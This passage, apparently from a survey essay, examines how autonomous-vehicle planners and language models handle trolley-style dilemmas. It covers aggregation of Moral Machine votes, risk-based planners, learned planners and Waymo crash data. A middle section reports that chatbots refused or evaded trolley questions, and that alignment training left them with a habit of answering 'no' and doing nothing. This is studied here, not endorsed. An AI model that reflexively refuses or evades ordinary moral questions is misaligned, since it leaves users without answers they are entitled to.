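This gives an engineer an exchange rate between swerving and lives, which ratings of acceptability couldn't. Dividing the swerving penalty by the value of one person gives the number of extra lives at which the model predicts that visitors will split evenly between staying and swerving. That number describes how visitors choose, but it doesn't show how bad a swerve is. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about patients waiting for kidneys. If people would choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much.

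The model of Agrawal and colleagues also applies its penalty once per swerve, whereas the illustration applies L to every death the swerve causes. Suppose the car can swerve into one person to save two, or into four to save five. The model applies the same penalty in both cases, while the illustration applies L once in the first and four times in the second. A single penalty per swerve would also count against steering onto an empty shoulder. That problem can't show up in the Moral Machine, because somebody dies in all of its dilemmas.

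Agrawal and colleagues then trained a neural network on the same choices and used it to find where their simpler model went wrong. In one dilemma, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, more than 99% of the 649 visitors who saw it let the car hit the people. Both models strongly predicted that visitors would save the people, and the researchers suspect that the 99% figure is noise. Fitting a model to all the votes therefore has an advantage over copying the vote on each dilemma, which here would have made a planner run over four people to save the pets.

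But a model that fits the votes better can give a planner a worse rule. The researchers used the network to find several patterns in the votes, including one they call "criminal dehumanization", and confirmed them in separate experiments. A manufacturer would have good reason to remove such patterns, even though a psychologist wants a model to include them.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on the system of Noothigattu and colleagues and looks for rules that combine voters' preferences into results as close as possible to an approximate "ground truth" about ethics. It proves that many efficient rules have the desired properties, but none of these rules can restore a feature that the voters' models left out.

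### The same crash with odds

All these weights come from choices in which death is certain. We can see how much that matters by adding odds to the road case, again as an illustration. Each of the five has a 0.2 chance of being killed if the car stays in its lane, and the person on the shoulder has a 0.9 chance if it swerves.

- Staying costs 5 × 0.2 = 1.0.
- Swerving costs 0.9 × (1 + L).

The planner swerves only if L is below about 0.11. With L = 0 it swerves, because the penalty for swerving is 0.9 and the penalty for staying is 1.0. With L = 3 it stays, because the penalty for swerving rises to 3.6. Both planners pass the Switch test, where the penalty for acting is 1 and 4 respectively, against 5 for doing nothing. Any L from 0 up to 4 passes Switch, but in this crash the car stays for all but the lowest 3% of that range.

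Researchers could narrow the range by surveying people about odds directly, keeping the risk to the five unchanged and varying the risk to the one. If people stop favouring the swerve when the one person's chance of death passes 0.5, their L is about 1, since 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.0. If they stop at 0.25, their L is about 3. These answers would be more useful for designing a planner than more answers to Switch, but the estimate would be rough. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and a preference for braking in lane would be hard to tell apart from a high L.

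### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, started from probabilities instead of verdicts. Their planner samples many paths, as ordinary planners do, and calculates the risk each path creates for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do.

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on the chance of serious injury in American crash records, and depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The model has separate settings for people inside and outside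 vehicles. It ignores age and sex, and does not rank death against a lifelong injury. For each road user, the planner records the highest risk at any moment along the path.

It then sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if nothing better exists. This can keep the car behind a group of cyclists when overtaking them would be too dangerous. If valid paths remain, the planner picks one by adding up the costs of risk, comfort and progress. If none remain, it considers risk alone, using four principles:

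- **Bayes:** keep the average risk low.
- **Equality:** keep the average difference between people's risks low.
- **Maximin:** keep the worst possible harm low, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

The risk cost is a weighted sum:

risk cost = w_B × Bayes + w_E × equality + w_M × maximin − w_B × responsibility

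The equations in the preprint contain two mistakes. The last term is printed as a second Bayes term, which would cancel the first. The responsibility term is also a plain sum, whereas the Bayes term is divided by the number of road users. With six road users, the risk to anyone with a responsibility above one-sixth would count negatively, so the planner would gain by endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say they designed the responsibility term to prevent this, so they presumably meant to divide both terms by the number of road users.

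In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated traffic couldn't react to the car. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was clearly lower under the ethical one.

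The crashes in the simulations are weaker evidence. They broadly followed the same pattern, but the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the two planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents, and either could be the reason. So far, the planner does well mainly on the quantity it was built to reduce.

The risk cost does not distinguish killing from letting die, or a means from a side effect, so the planner scores the plain road case and its variant alike. But minimising the risk cost still differs from minimising expected deaths, as the road case with odds shows. This calculation sets the harm to 1 for anyone the car hits, uses equal weights, and counts the six people outside the car. (Adding the car as a seventh road user at no risk leaves the winners unchanged.) Staying gives an average risk of 0.17,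 an average difference of 0.07 and a worst harm of 1. Swerving gives 0.15, 0.30 and 1. Swerving would therefore cause fewer expected deaths, but the planner stays because swerving would put nearly all the risk on one person.

The table compares this with the two settings of L. Each cell gives the choice, then the cost of staying and the cost of swerving.

| Crash | L = 0 | L = 3 | Equal-weight risk cost |
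|---|---|---|---|
| Five in the lane, one on the shoulder, deaths certain | Swerve (5 and 1) | Swerve (5 and 4) | Swerve (2.17 and 1.50) |
| Five in the lane at 0.2 each, one on the shoulder at 0.9 | Swerve (1.0 and 0.9) | Stay (1.0 and 3.6) | Stay (1.23 and 1.45) |
| One in the lane at 0.9, five on the shoulder at 0.2 each | Stay (0.9 and 1.0) | Stay (0.9 and 4.0) | Swerve (1.45 and 1.23) |

In the first two crashes, the risk-based planner acts the same as one that heavily penalises swerving. In the third, only the risk-based planner leaves its lane. It does so to spread the risk more evenly, but it endangers five people who were safe and raises the expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.0. Some people might think that fair, but many of those who would keep the car in its lane in the second crash would surely object to the swerve in the third. An engineer who tested the planner only on the first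 two crashes would not discover this difference.

The result depends on the weights. In the second crash, the planner would swerve if the equality principle had less than one-fourteenth the weight of the Bayes principle. Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend particular weights or a maximum risk. They want road users to agree on them, and they plan to study what people prefer. The planner would therefore still rely on public judgement, but people would be judging settings whose effects are much harder to picture than those of a trolley case.

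A planner's designers must also decide whose risk to count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) sets out three versions of a risk cost. An egoistic planner counts the risk that others pose to the car, an altruistic one counts the risk that the car poses to others, and a collective one weights the two equally. In the road case the passengers are safe on either path, so the egoistic cost is the same whether the car hits one person or five.

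### Scoring a path by people's reasons

Most drives involve no crash, and Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues built a rule for one everyday situation, overtaking a cyclist, after interviewing specialists about it. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) adds a supervisor to an ordinary planner. The supervisor tracks how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of three parties, scoring the fit for each from 0 to 1.

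- The **policymaker** wants the car to keep to its lane. The score falls as the car moves across the centre line.
- The **cyclist** wants to be safe and comfortable. The score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds.
- The **driver** wants to get on. The score falls once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor makes the planner search for a new path and can temporarily lower the penalty for entering the oncoming lane. In the one case the researchers simulated, the ordinary planner followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, the car overtook, and the trip took 18 seconds.

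The supervisor can detect that someone has grounds for complaint, but it doesn't decide between complaints. The overtaking manoeuvre itself lowered the policymaker's score. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't resolve such conflicts and leave the choice of a new path to the planner.

The formulas nevertheless contain a trade-off between the parties. The driver's score is e^(−0.2t), where t is the number of seconds beyond the first ten, and the policymaker's is e^(−0.2d), where d is the number of metres over the line. Both use 0.2, so driving one metre into the oncoming lane counts as much as making the driver wait one more second. The researchers took their thresholds for distance and waiting time from studies of cyclists and drivers, but present the 0.2 as adjustable and offer no evidence that the two are equally bad.

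*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, a companion paper by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), scores the paths themselves. It gives each party an explicit weight and compares four paths: overtaking the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. The paper is partly a response to Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo's criticism of the risk-based planner. They found it unclear how Geisslinger and colleagues had selected their principles and how the planner settled conflicts between them.

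With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This is surprising because the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed had consistently put safety first. The overtake probably scored so well because each party's score is an average over the whole trip. If a close pass drops the cyclist's score to 0.2 for one second of a 20-second trip and leaves it at 1 for the rest, the average is still 0.96, so the dangerous moment barely affects it. Staying behind the cyclist at a steady 0.5 looks far worse. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this problem by using the highest risk at any moment, which suits safety better, although an average may be reasonable for impatience.

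The companion paper also multiplies every score by a "balance" factor, which is meant to stop designers from ignoring one of the parties. The factor depends only on the weights, so it scales the scores of all four paths equally and can't change which path is chosen. If a party gets no weight, the factor is zero and all the paths tie. It works as a warning to whoever sets the weights, and small changes to the weights were enough to change the chosen path.

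Researchers can at least check parts of these scores. They can ask cyclists how close is too close without asking them to judge a death. They can also ask whether a score has the right form, such as whether it should change gradually or all at once. Suryana and colleagues' policymaker score treats crossing the line as a matter of degree, but they note that a police officer may think a car has either crossed a double line or it hasn't.

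## Learned planners and language models trained or tested on human judgements

A learned planner has no hand-written penalty for swerving, so any reluctance to swerve comes from its training. If that training relies on human judgements, the planner could acquire people's omission bias without anyone intending it. One recent study reports this effect. Other researchers have found what looks like omission bias in language models, which some experimental driving systems now use.

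### Two raters and 200 crashes

*The Ethical Decision Head* presents a small neural network, built by a team at Stony Brook University, that is designed to take over from a car's ordinary planner when braking can't prevent a collision. The network chooses whether the car stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios and encoded each as 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each path. They trained the network on 160 scenarios and kept 40 for testing.

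The human judgements came from two people recruited from a college population, neither of whom had studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics. They compared pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. A reward model then learned to score manoeuvres in a way that fitted their choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, in which only the gap between two scores matters. If manoeuvre A scores 2 and manoeuvre B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater actually chose B, training narrows or reverses the gap. The network then practised on the scenarios for two million steps, and its reward at each step was

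total reward = 0.7 × reward model's score + 0.3 × fixed safety reward

The researchers compared the network's choices with a simple rule of hitting the fewest pedestrians. The network agreed with the rule 42.5% of the time on the test scenarios. When they removed the reward model and trained the network only on a reward from the simulated environment, agreement peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the raters had preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, and that the network had learned this preference accurately.

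### Did omission bias get into the planner?

The network trained on human feedback did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios. Under the rule, the correct answer was to swerve left in 100 of them, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40. Omission bias should make a network reluctant to swerve in either direction, but this one still swerved right.

The network may even have swerved right quite reliably when that was correct. A score of 42.5% on 40 scenarios means 17 correct answers. If the test set had the same mix as the full set, staying on course was correct in 12 scenarios, swerving left in 20 and swerving right in eight. A network that always stayed on course would have scored 12. To reach 17 without ever swerving left, this one must have correctly swerved right at least five times out of eight. The researchers also report that it departed from the rule in about half of all scenarios,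 as you'd expect if it got the scenarios that required swerving left wrong and nearly everything else right.

The raters may have objected to swerving left in particular, for example because of the risk of meeting oncoming traffic, but that wouldn't be omission bias. Self-sacrifice doesn't explain the result well either. The rule counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians would usually be following the rule. The paper doesn't report how often the raters preferred staying on course, which would be the most direct evidence.

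A training failure seems more likely. A network that learns by trial and error can start avoiding an action after a few bad scores and then try it too rarely to learn that it was good. The researchers write in one chart's caption that the reward model overfit to "human preference noise", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it learned the raters' preference faithfully.

The comparison can't show whether the raters' choices or the training caused the network never to swerve left, because removing the reward model removes both the raters' opinions and the system that learned from them. A better control would keep the reward model and train it on the rule's answers. If the network still never swerved left, the training would be at fault, but if it started to, the raters' choices would be the more likely cause.

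The researchers ran another control, which they call Kantian, where the right answer is always to stay on course. The network learned this reliably, and they took that as evidence that their system worked. But a system that tends to get stuck on one action would pass this test too. The rule also has little to do with Kant, since it would keep the car heading for five people even when it could swerve onto an empty shoulder.

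The two percentages may not measure the same thing. No whole number of scenarios out of 40 or 200 gives 90.3%, so that figure could be an average taken during training, and a "peak" is the highest value in a run. The gap is still too large to be due to the small test set, because 17 out of 40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 58%. Training on the two raters' choices made the network worse at following the rule, and on the full set of scenarios it would have done better by always swerving left.

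An older experiment had more success with a less contentious judgement. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gave a simulated car a reward that covered collisions and driving straight but ignored the injured cats lying in some lanes. After the researchers added examples of human driving that steered around the cats, the car learned to avoid them while still driving reasonably well. The researchers produced these examples by hand, so the experiment shows that training can pass on a clear judgement, but not what happens when the judgements are inconsistent or biased.

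### Putting trolley cases to language models

Far more studies have tested language models, because asking one about a trolley problem takes only a few lines of text. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, was more likely to endorse sacrificing one person than GPT-4o, which answers without that step. The philosopher Himmelreich, who had called extreme crashes a distraction from ordinary driving, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and four wordings in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026).

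The original wording names the trolley problem and asks "Should I pull the lever?" The second swaps the order of "yes" and "no", the third describes the scene, and the fourth asks whether the act is morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured sacrificing the one person, from 100 requests each. Only the o3 models reason before answering.

| Model | Case | Original | Order swapped | Scene described | "Permissible?" |
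|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Switch | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | Footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Switch | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | Switch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | Footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | Switch | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| o3 | Footbridge | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

All four models favoured acting more often in Switch than in Footbridge, whatever the wording. Humans show the same order, so all four models would pass a test based on order alone. The percentages were much less stable, and GPT-4o went from hardly ever pulling the lever under one wording to always pulling it under another.

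The low figure for GPT-4o came mostly from refusals and evasive answers, which made up 69% of its responses to the original question. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had answered "yes" to the same question 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the software around the model, such as a safety filter. A planner that relied on a model hosted by a third party could change in the same way after passing its tests.

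Researchers also disagree about how to count a refusal. Himmelreich treats it as a safety feature that reveals nothing about the model's moral leanings. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked ChatGPT and Claude again until they chose an option. *CORDA* (2026) scores a refusal as the default outcome, so a model that won't discuss the footbridge case gets the same score as one that lets the five die. That seems right for a car, which keeps moving whether or not its software produces an answer, but it can make a cautious chatbot appear to have omission bias.

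*CORDA* also addresses the objection that moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers. In some of its tests, the model receives a ranked list of rules, for example to avoid direct physical harm first and to minimise the number of people harmed second. Pushing the man is wrong under that ranking, even if philosophers disagree about the case. The test measures whether the model follows the priorities it has been given, which a manufacturer would need to know once somebody had chosen them.

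### Distance from the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine has also become a common benchmark for language models. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put its dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' answers broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the way earlier studies presented the options had biased their results. Even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. Oh and Demberg concluded that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold.

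For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put up to 10,000 dilemmas of this kind to each model. As in the original experiment, they estimated nine preferences from the choices. They then combined these into one score, the model's distance from people:

distance = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Each m is the strength of one of the model's preferences, and each h is the human figure. One of the nine, the preference for staying on course over swerving, was only 0.06 among the website's visitors, so the score is a poor guide to swerving. If one model matches people on everything except that it prefers swerving by 0.06, its distance is 0.12. If another differs from people only in its preference for sparing the young, which is 0.29 instead of 0.49, its distance is 0.20. The first model gets the better score even though its preference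 is the opposite of people's on the only one of the nine that concerns how the car moves. An engineer would have to look at the nine figures separately to see this.

### Omission bias, or a habit of answering "no"

Suppose you have hit a deer on a forest road, and it's lying in pain. A friend with you knows how to put it down humanely. In one version, your friend is waiting for your word, and you must decide whether to have them do it. In the other, your friend is about to do it, and you must decide whether to stop them. If you think the deer should die, you'll answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and if you think it should live, you'll do the reverse. Answering no to both means not intervening, whether the deer lives or dies.

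The example comes from Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, who count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias. The attraction of such pairs is that nobody has to know what should happen to the deer. The answers contradict each other, and that is a fault under any moral theory that cares only about the outcome. (Someone who thinks it wrong to interfere with a friend's decision could defend them.)

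*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans from a representative sample answered 13 moral dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing more often than people did. Unlike people, they also leaned towards "no" when a question was reworded so that "yes" became the equivalent answer. Both biases appeared again with reworded dilemmas and with everyday disputes adapted from Reddit.

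To get many more than 13 dilemmas, Lee and colleagues used a language model to write paired versions of 657 scenarios, then had it answer them in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher. They kept the 218 scenarios on which at least two of these roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The table shows how five of their eight models performed.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
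|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model answered no to both questions less often. That column isn't enough on its own, because Gemini mostly makes the opposite error. The rates also depend on which scenarios were chosen. On average, the eight models answered no to both questions 30% of the time on the selected scenarios but about 12% of the time on a sample of the rejected ones.

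Asking a model to state the relevant moral principle before answering reduced the average rate, though some answers changed to a double yes. Asking for a tentative answer and then an argument against it made the results worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model has answered no, its later reasoning tends to support that answer.

A more basic problem with the scoring is that "no" is the answer that leaves things alone in every pair. A model that answered "no" to every question would therefore have an omission bias of 100% without being sensitive to omissions at all. This is a real possibility, since *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested an older generation of models and found that they leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

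Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, took the yes–no bias apart using 20 dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million requests. Suppose a model answers no 90% of the time when asked if it approves of a sacrifice, and also 90% of the time when asked if it opposes it. Judging by the first question, it favours the sacrifice 10% of the time, and judging by the second, 90%. Call these p₁ and p₂. Then

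stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1 = 0

bias = p₁ − p₂ = −0.8

The model favours neither side on the sacrifice but is strongly biased towards answering "no". Huang also swapped the order of the answers to separate the effect of the word from that of its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased by this method, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. One could learn little about either model's moral leanings from a single yes-or-no answer. Huang got more consistent results by letting models answer in their own words and having a second model classify the decision.

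Cheung and colleagues reported omission bias and yes–no bias separately, so a preference for answering "no" doesn't fully explain their finding. However, they used fewer dilemmas and older models. Huang's experiments used newer models but weren't designed to measure omission bias. Measuring how much omission bias recent models have would require combining the two designs, so that "yes" sometimes means acting and sometimes means not acting.

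The last of the four experiments by Cheung and colleagues is the most relevant to learned planners because it was designed to find the source of the biases. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the original trained only on text, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier attributes these biases to the process of aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

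This is better evidence than the Stony Brook experiment that training on human preferences can produce omission bias, though it comes from one family of models, and turning a model into a chatbot involves more than one kind of training. It also suggests that the chatbot didn't just copy people's omission bias. If it had, it should have been about as biased as they are, and Centaur, which learned from people's actual decisions, should have picked up the bias too. Perhaps people who rate chatbots reward cautious answers on all sorts of topics, and the caution carries over to moral dilemmas. If so, a manufacturer could train a planner on human feedback about smooth and careful driving, without showing it any dilemmas, and still produce a car that is too reluctant to swerve.

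Paired questions could detect this in a driving system that uses a language model. In one version of the plain road case, the car will stay in its lane unless the model orders a swerve. In the other, the car will steer onto the shoulder unless the model cancels the manoeuvre. The people, speeds and risks are the same in both versions. If the model doesn't intervene in either, the car's default action determines who gets hit.

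### Driving models that "think before they swerve"

Nobody seems to have published such a test on a current driving model that reasons in language, though press coverage can give a different impression. *A new AI model wants self-driving cars to think before they swerve* (Agarwal, July 2026) reported on a system from Seoul National University that scores a car's safety choices in real time. The Next Web identifies it as SafeDrive, by a team under Jun Won Choi, and adds that "the car shows its work".

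In the underlying paper, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, use "reasoning" to mean calculating scores. The system doesn't reason in language, and it doesn't learn from anybody's moral judgements. It generates candidate paths, predicts how nearby road users would move if the car took each one, and estimates the chance of avoiding a collision with each of them at each moment. It then multiplies these chances:

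no-collision score = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

A second score measures whether the path stays within the drivable area. SafeDrive combines both with scores for progress, comfort, time to collision and similarity to human driving, and chooses the path with the highest total. In tests on recorded traffic, its paths led to 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes, or 0.5%.

This scoring doesn't weigh one victim against another. The product estimates the chance of hitting nobody, not the number of people the car will hit. Suppose the chances of a collision match the chances of death in the version of the road case where each of the five has a 0.2 chance of being killed and the person on the shoulder has a 0.9 chance. The no-collision score is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, for staying and 0.1 for swerving. The system would stay, even though swerving has slightly lower expected harm. If a collision were certain on both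 paths, both scores would be zero, even if the car would hit five people on one path and one person on the other.

Other systems reason in words. *HybridDriveVLA* (Bassole, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that works through a scene step by step before choosing where to drive, but reports its performance on comfort, progress and collisions. *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues) proposes a framework for evaluating how language models decide in ethical dilemmas involving autonomous vehicles. It notes that little is known about the ethical decisions of such models, although they can already perform driving tasks.

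*CARE-Drive* (2026), from Delft University of Technology, is the closest thing to a suitable test. It examines whether vision–language models, which take in images as well as text, change their driving decisions in response to human reasons. The models responded to some kinds of reason more than others. The framework is based on meaningful human control, the idea that an automated system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved. This is a better aim than agreement with a survey, because the same decision can be made for very different reasons.

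### Why a matching answer doesn't show a matching reason

Suppose three planners all stay in their lane in that road case, and most people in a survey choose the same. The first planner has a heavy penalty for swerving into people. The second is SafeDrive, which might stay because the shoulder is outside the drivable area. The third has a training fault and never swerves right. All three match the majority answer, but they will behave differently when the scene changes. If the shoulder becomes an ordinary lane, SafeDrive loses one of its reasons for staying. If the person leaves the shoulder, the first planner should swerve, while the third will still drive into the five people.

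Language models can match the pattern of human answers through a process even less like ours. *A moral Turing test* put Greene's dilemmas to two GPT-3.5 models, which reproduced the difference between human judgements of personal and impersonal harm. Greene attributes this difference in people to an emotional reaction, perhaps acquired over years of learning that shoving others ends badly. GPT-3.5 has no such experience, but it was trained on a great deal of text by people who feel that reaction, and probably on many discussions of the footbridge dilemma itself. It could therefore reproduce the pattern without anything like the process that produces it in us.

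Asking a model for its reasons is of limited help, because those reasons can change more often than its verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their reasoning mode switched on and off (or, for one model, set to its minimum). The scenarios included Switch, Footbridge, Loop and an autonomous-vehicle case. Each model gave a verdict and named the ethical theory behind it. Changing the mode altered the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the named theory in 9% to 19%. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in 8% of scenarios and its theory in 19%.

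Some of that difference is noise. The models chose from six theories but only two verdicts, and even when Madur repeated a question in the same mode, the theory varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. This noise is a reason to trust the stated theory less. If a model calls the same verdict utilitarian on one run and deontological on the next, an engineer can learn very little from the label about what the model will do in a new case. People don't reliably report their reasons either. Those who judged trolley cases by intention rarely mentioned it when Cushman and colleagues asked them to explain their judgements.

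Changing the case is more informative than asking for an explanation. Psychologists learned that muscle force affects people's judgements by replacing a pole with a trapdoor, and an engineer can test a planner in the same way by changing one detail of a crash at a time. She could make the shoulder an ordinary lane, remove the person standing on it, or mirror the whole scene from left to right. Mirroring is especially easy, and where traffic rules and lane layout don't favour one side, it is agreed that the planner should make the same choice in reverse. The Stony Brook network would have failed this test because it could swerve right but never left.

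## What vehicles on the road face and what law and standards require

An engineer who tests a planner by changing one detail of a crash at a time must choose which crashes to start from. These can be invented cases from surveys and philosophy papers or, now that driverless taxis have driven far enough, real crashes involving them. Several governments have also set out how they expect a car to behave.

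### 271 million miles

Waymo runs driverless taxis in and around five American cities. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes that injured | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
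|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| A cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| A motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Anyone | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Anyone, seriously or fatally | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

(The counts in the last two rows are worked out from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.)

No single correction would remove these differences, but some would shrink them. The human figures come from police records, which Waymo adjusts by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, but with only three such crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone.

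The comparison also covers only Waymo, and analysts object that its taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). There is less evidence from outside the company. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on British safety rules, cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. That study also used data from Waymo, and the department warns that other operators may get different results.

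### Whether any car had to choose a victim

Waymo's tables group crashes by what collided with what, so they don't show whether any of these crashes involved a choice between victims. A crash with a cyclist counts the same whether the next lane was empty or had children in it.

The crash counts put a rough upper limit on how often a car has to choose whom to hit. Waymo's cars had 24 crashes that injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If every one of them had forced the car to choose a victim, that would be one such choice every 11 million miles. A car could also have chosen to hit another vehicle, but counting all 183 injury crashes still gives only one every 1.5 million miles. The real rate must be far lower, since 88 of those 183 crashes were rear-end collisions, which are not much like trolley cases.

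To find out more, somebody would have to go through the reports that operators file with the American road safety regulator. Waymo lists the report numbers, so outsiders can look up the cases. Even a careful reader might miss a choice between two harms, though, because a collision report describes the path the car took and not the ones its planner rejected. If the car braked and hit a cyclist to avoid hitting a pedestrian, the pedestrian would be unhurt and might not appear in the report.

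The comparison also leaves out some of the most relevant crashes. Suppose a Waymo taxi swerves around a pedestrian, and a van in the next lane veers away from the taxi and hits a cyclist. The taxi saved one person by endangering another, but Waymo excludes the crash because nothing touched the taxi. This is fair, since police records don't count untouched vehicles either. The regulator's files may still include the crash if someone alleges that the taxi contributed to it.

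### Harm that only shows up in totals

A planner can also shift risk without any crash to report, for example by giving a cyclist more room and moving closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet passes cyclists 100 million times a year, with a one-in-10-million chance of injuring the cyclist each time. Driving 20 centimetres further out halves that chance but adds a one-in-50-million chance of injuring someone in an oncoming vehicle. On average, the fleet would then injure five fewer cyclists and two more people in oncoming vehicles each year.

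Those two people would have been safe under the old setting. But in the log of any single pass, the car would appear to overtake a bicycle normally, and the engineer who changed the setting may have thought of the change as a matter of comfort.

Injury totals for each group of road users are more informative. With human drivers, pedestrian crashes would make up 46% of the injury crashes in the first three rows of the table. With Waymo's cars they make up 29%, and the shares for cyclists and motorcyclists are higher than they would be with human drivers. All three groups are much safer around Waymo's cars, so the shift affects only which group benefits most. The shift may also be due to chance, because with only 24 crashes, one this large would happen about one time in five even if there were no real difference. Even after 271 million miles, the fleet has had too few injury crashes to show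 clearly how it distributes risk.

### The claim that a good car never meets a trolley case

Many people in the industry think the trolley problem is the wrong question. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, argues that journalists and philosophers discuss it but engineers don't. He says that a self-driving car must never get into such a situation, and that its designers program it never to react too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions also rejects the trolley problem as unrealistic.

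This is a sound design goal. A car that sees the five people early and slows down is better than one that chooses well between hitting them and hitting somebody else, and Waymo's figures suggest that early braking and attention prevent a great many injuries. But "never" is too strong as a prediction, because people step out from behind things and other drivers run red lights.

A manufacturer could get closer to "never" by driving more slowly, and a simple calculation gives an idea of the price. A car travelling at v metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes that slow it by 7 metres per second every second, needs this much room to stop:

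stopping distance = 0.2v + v²/14

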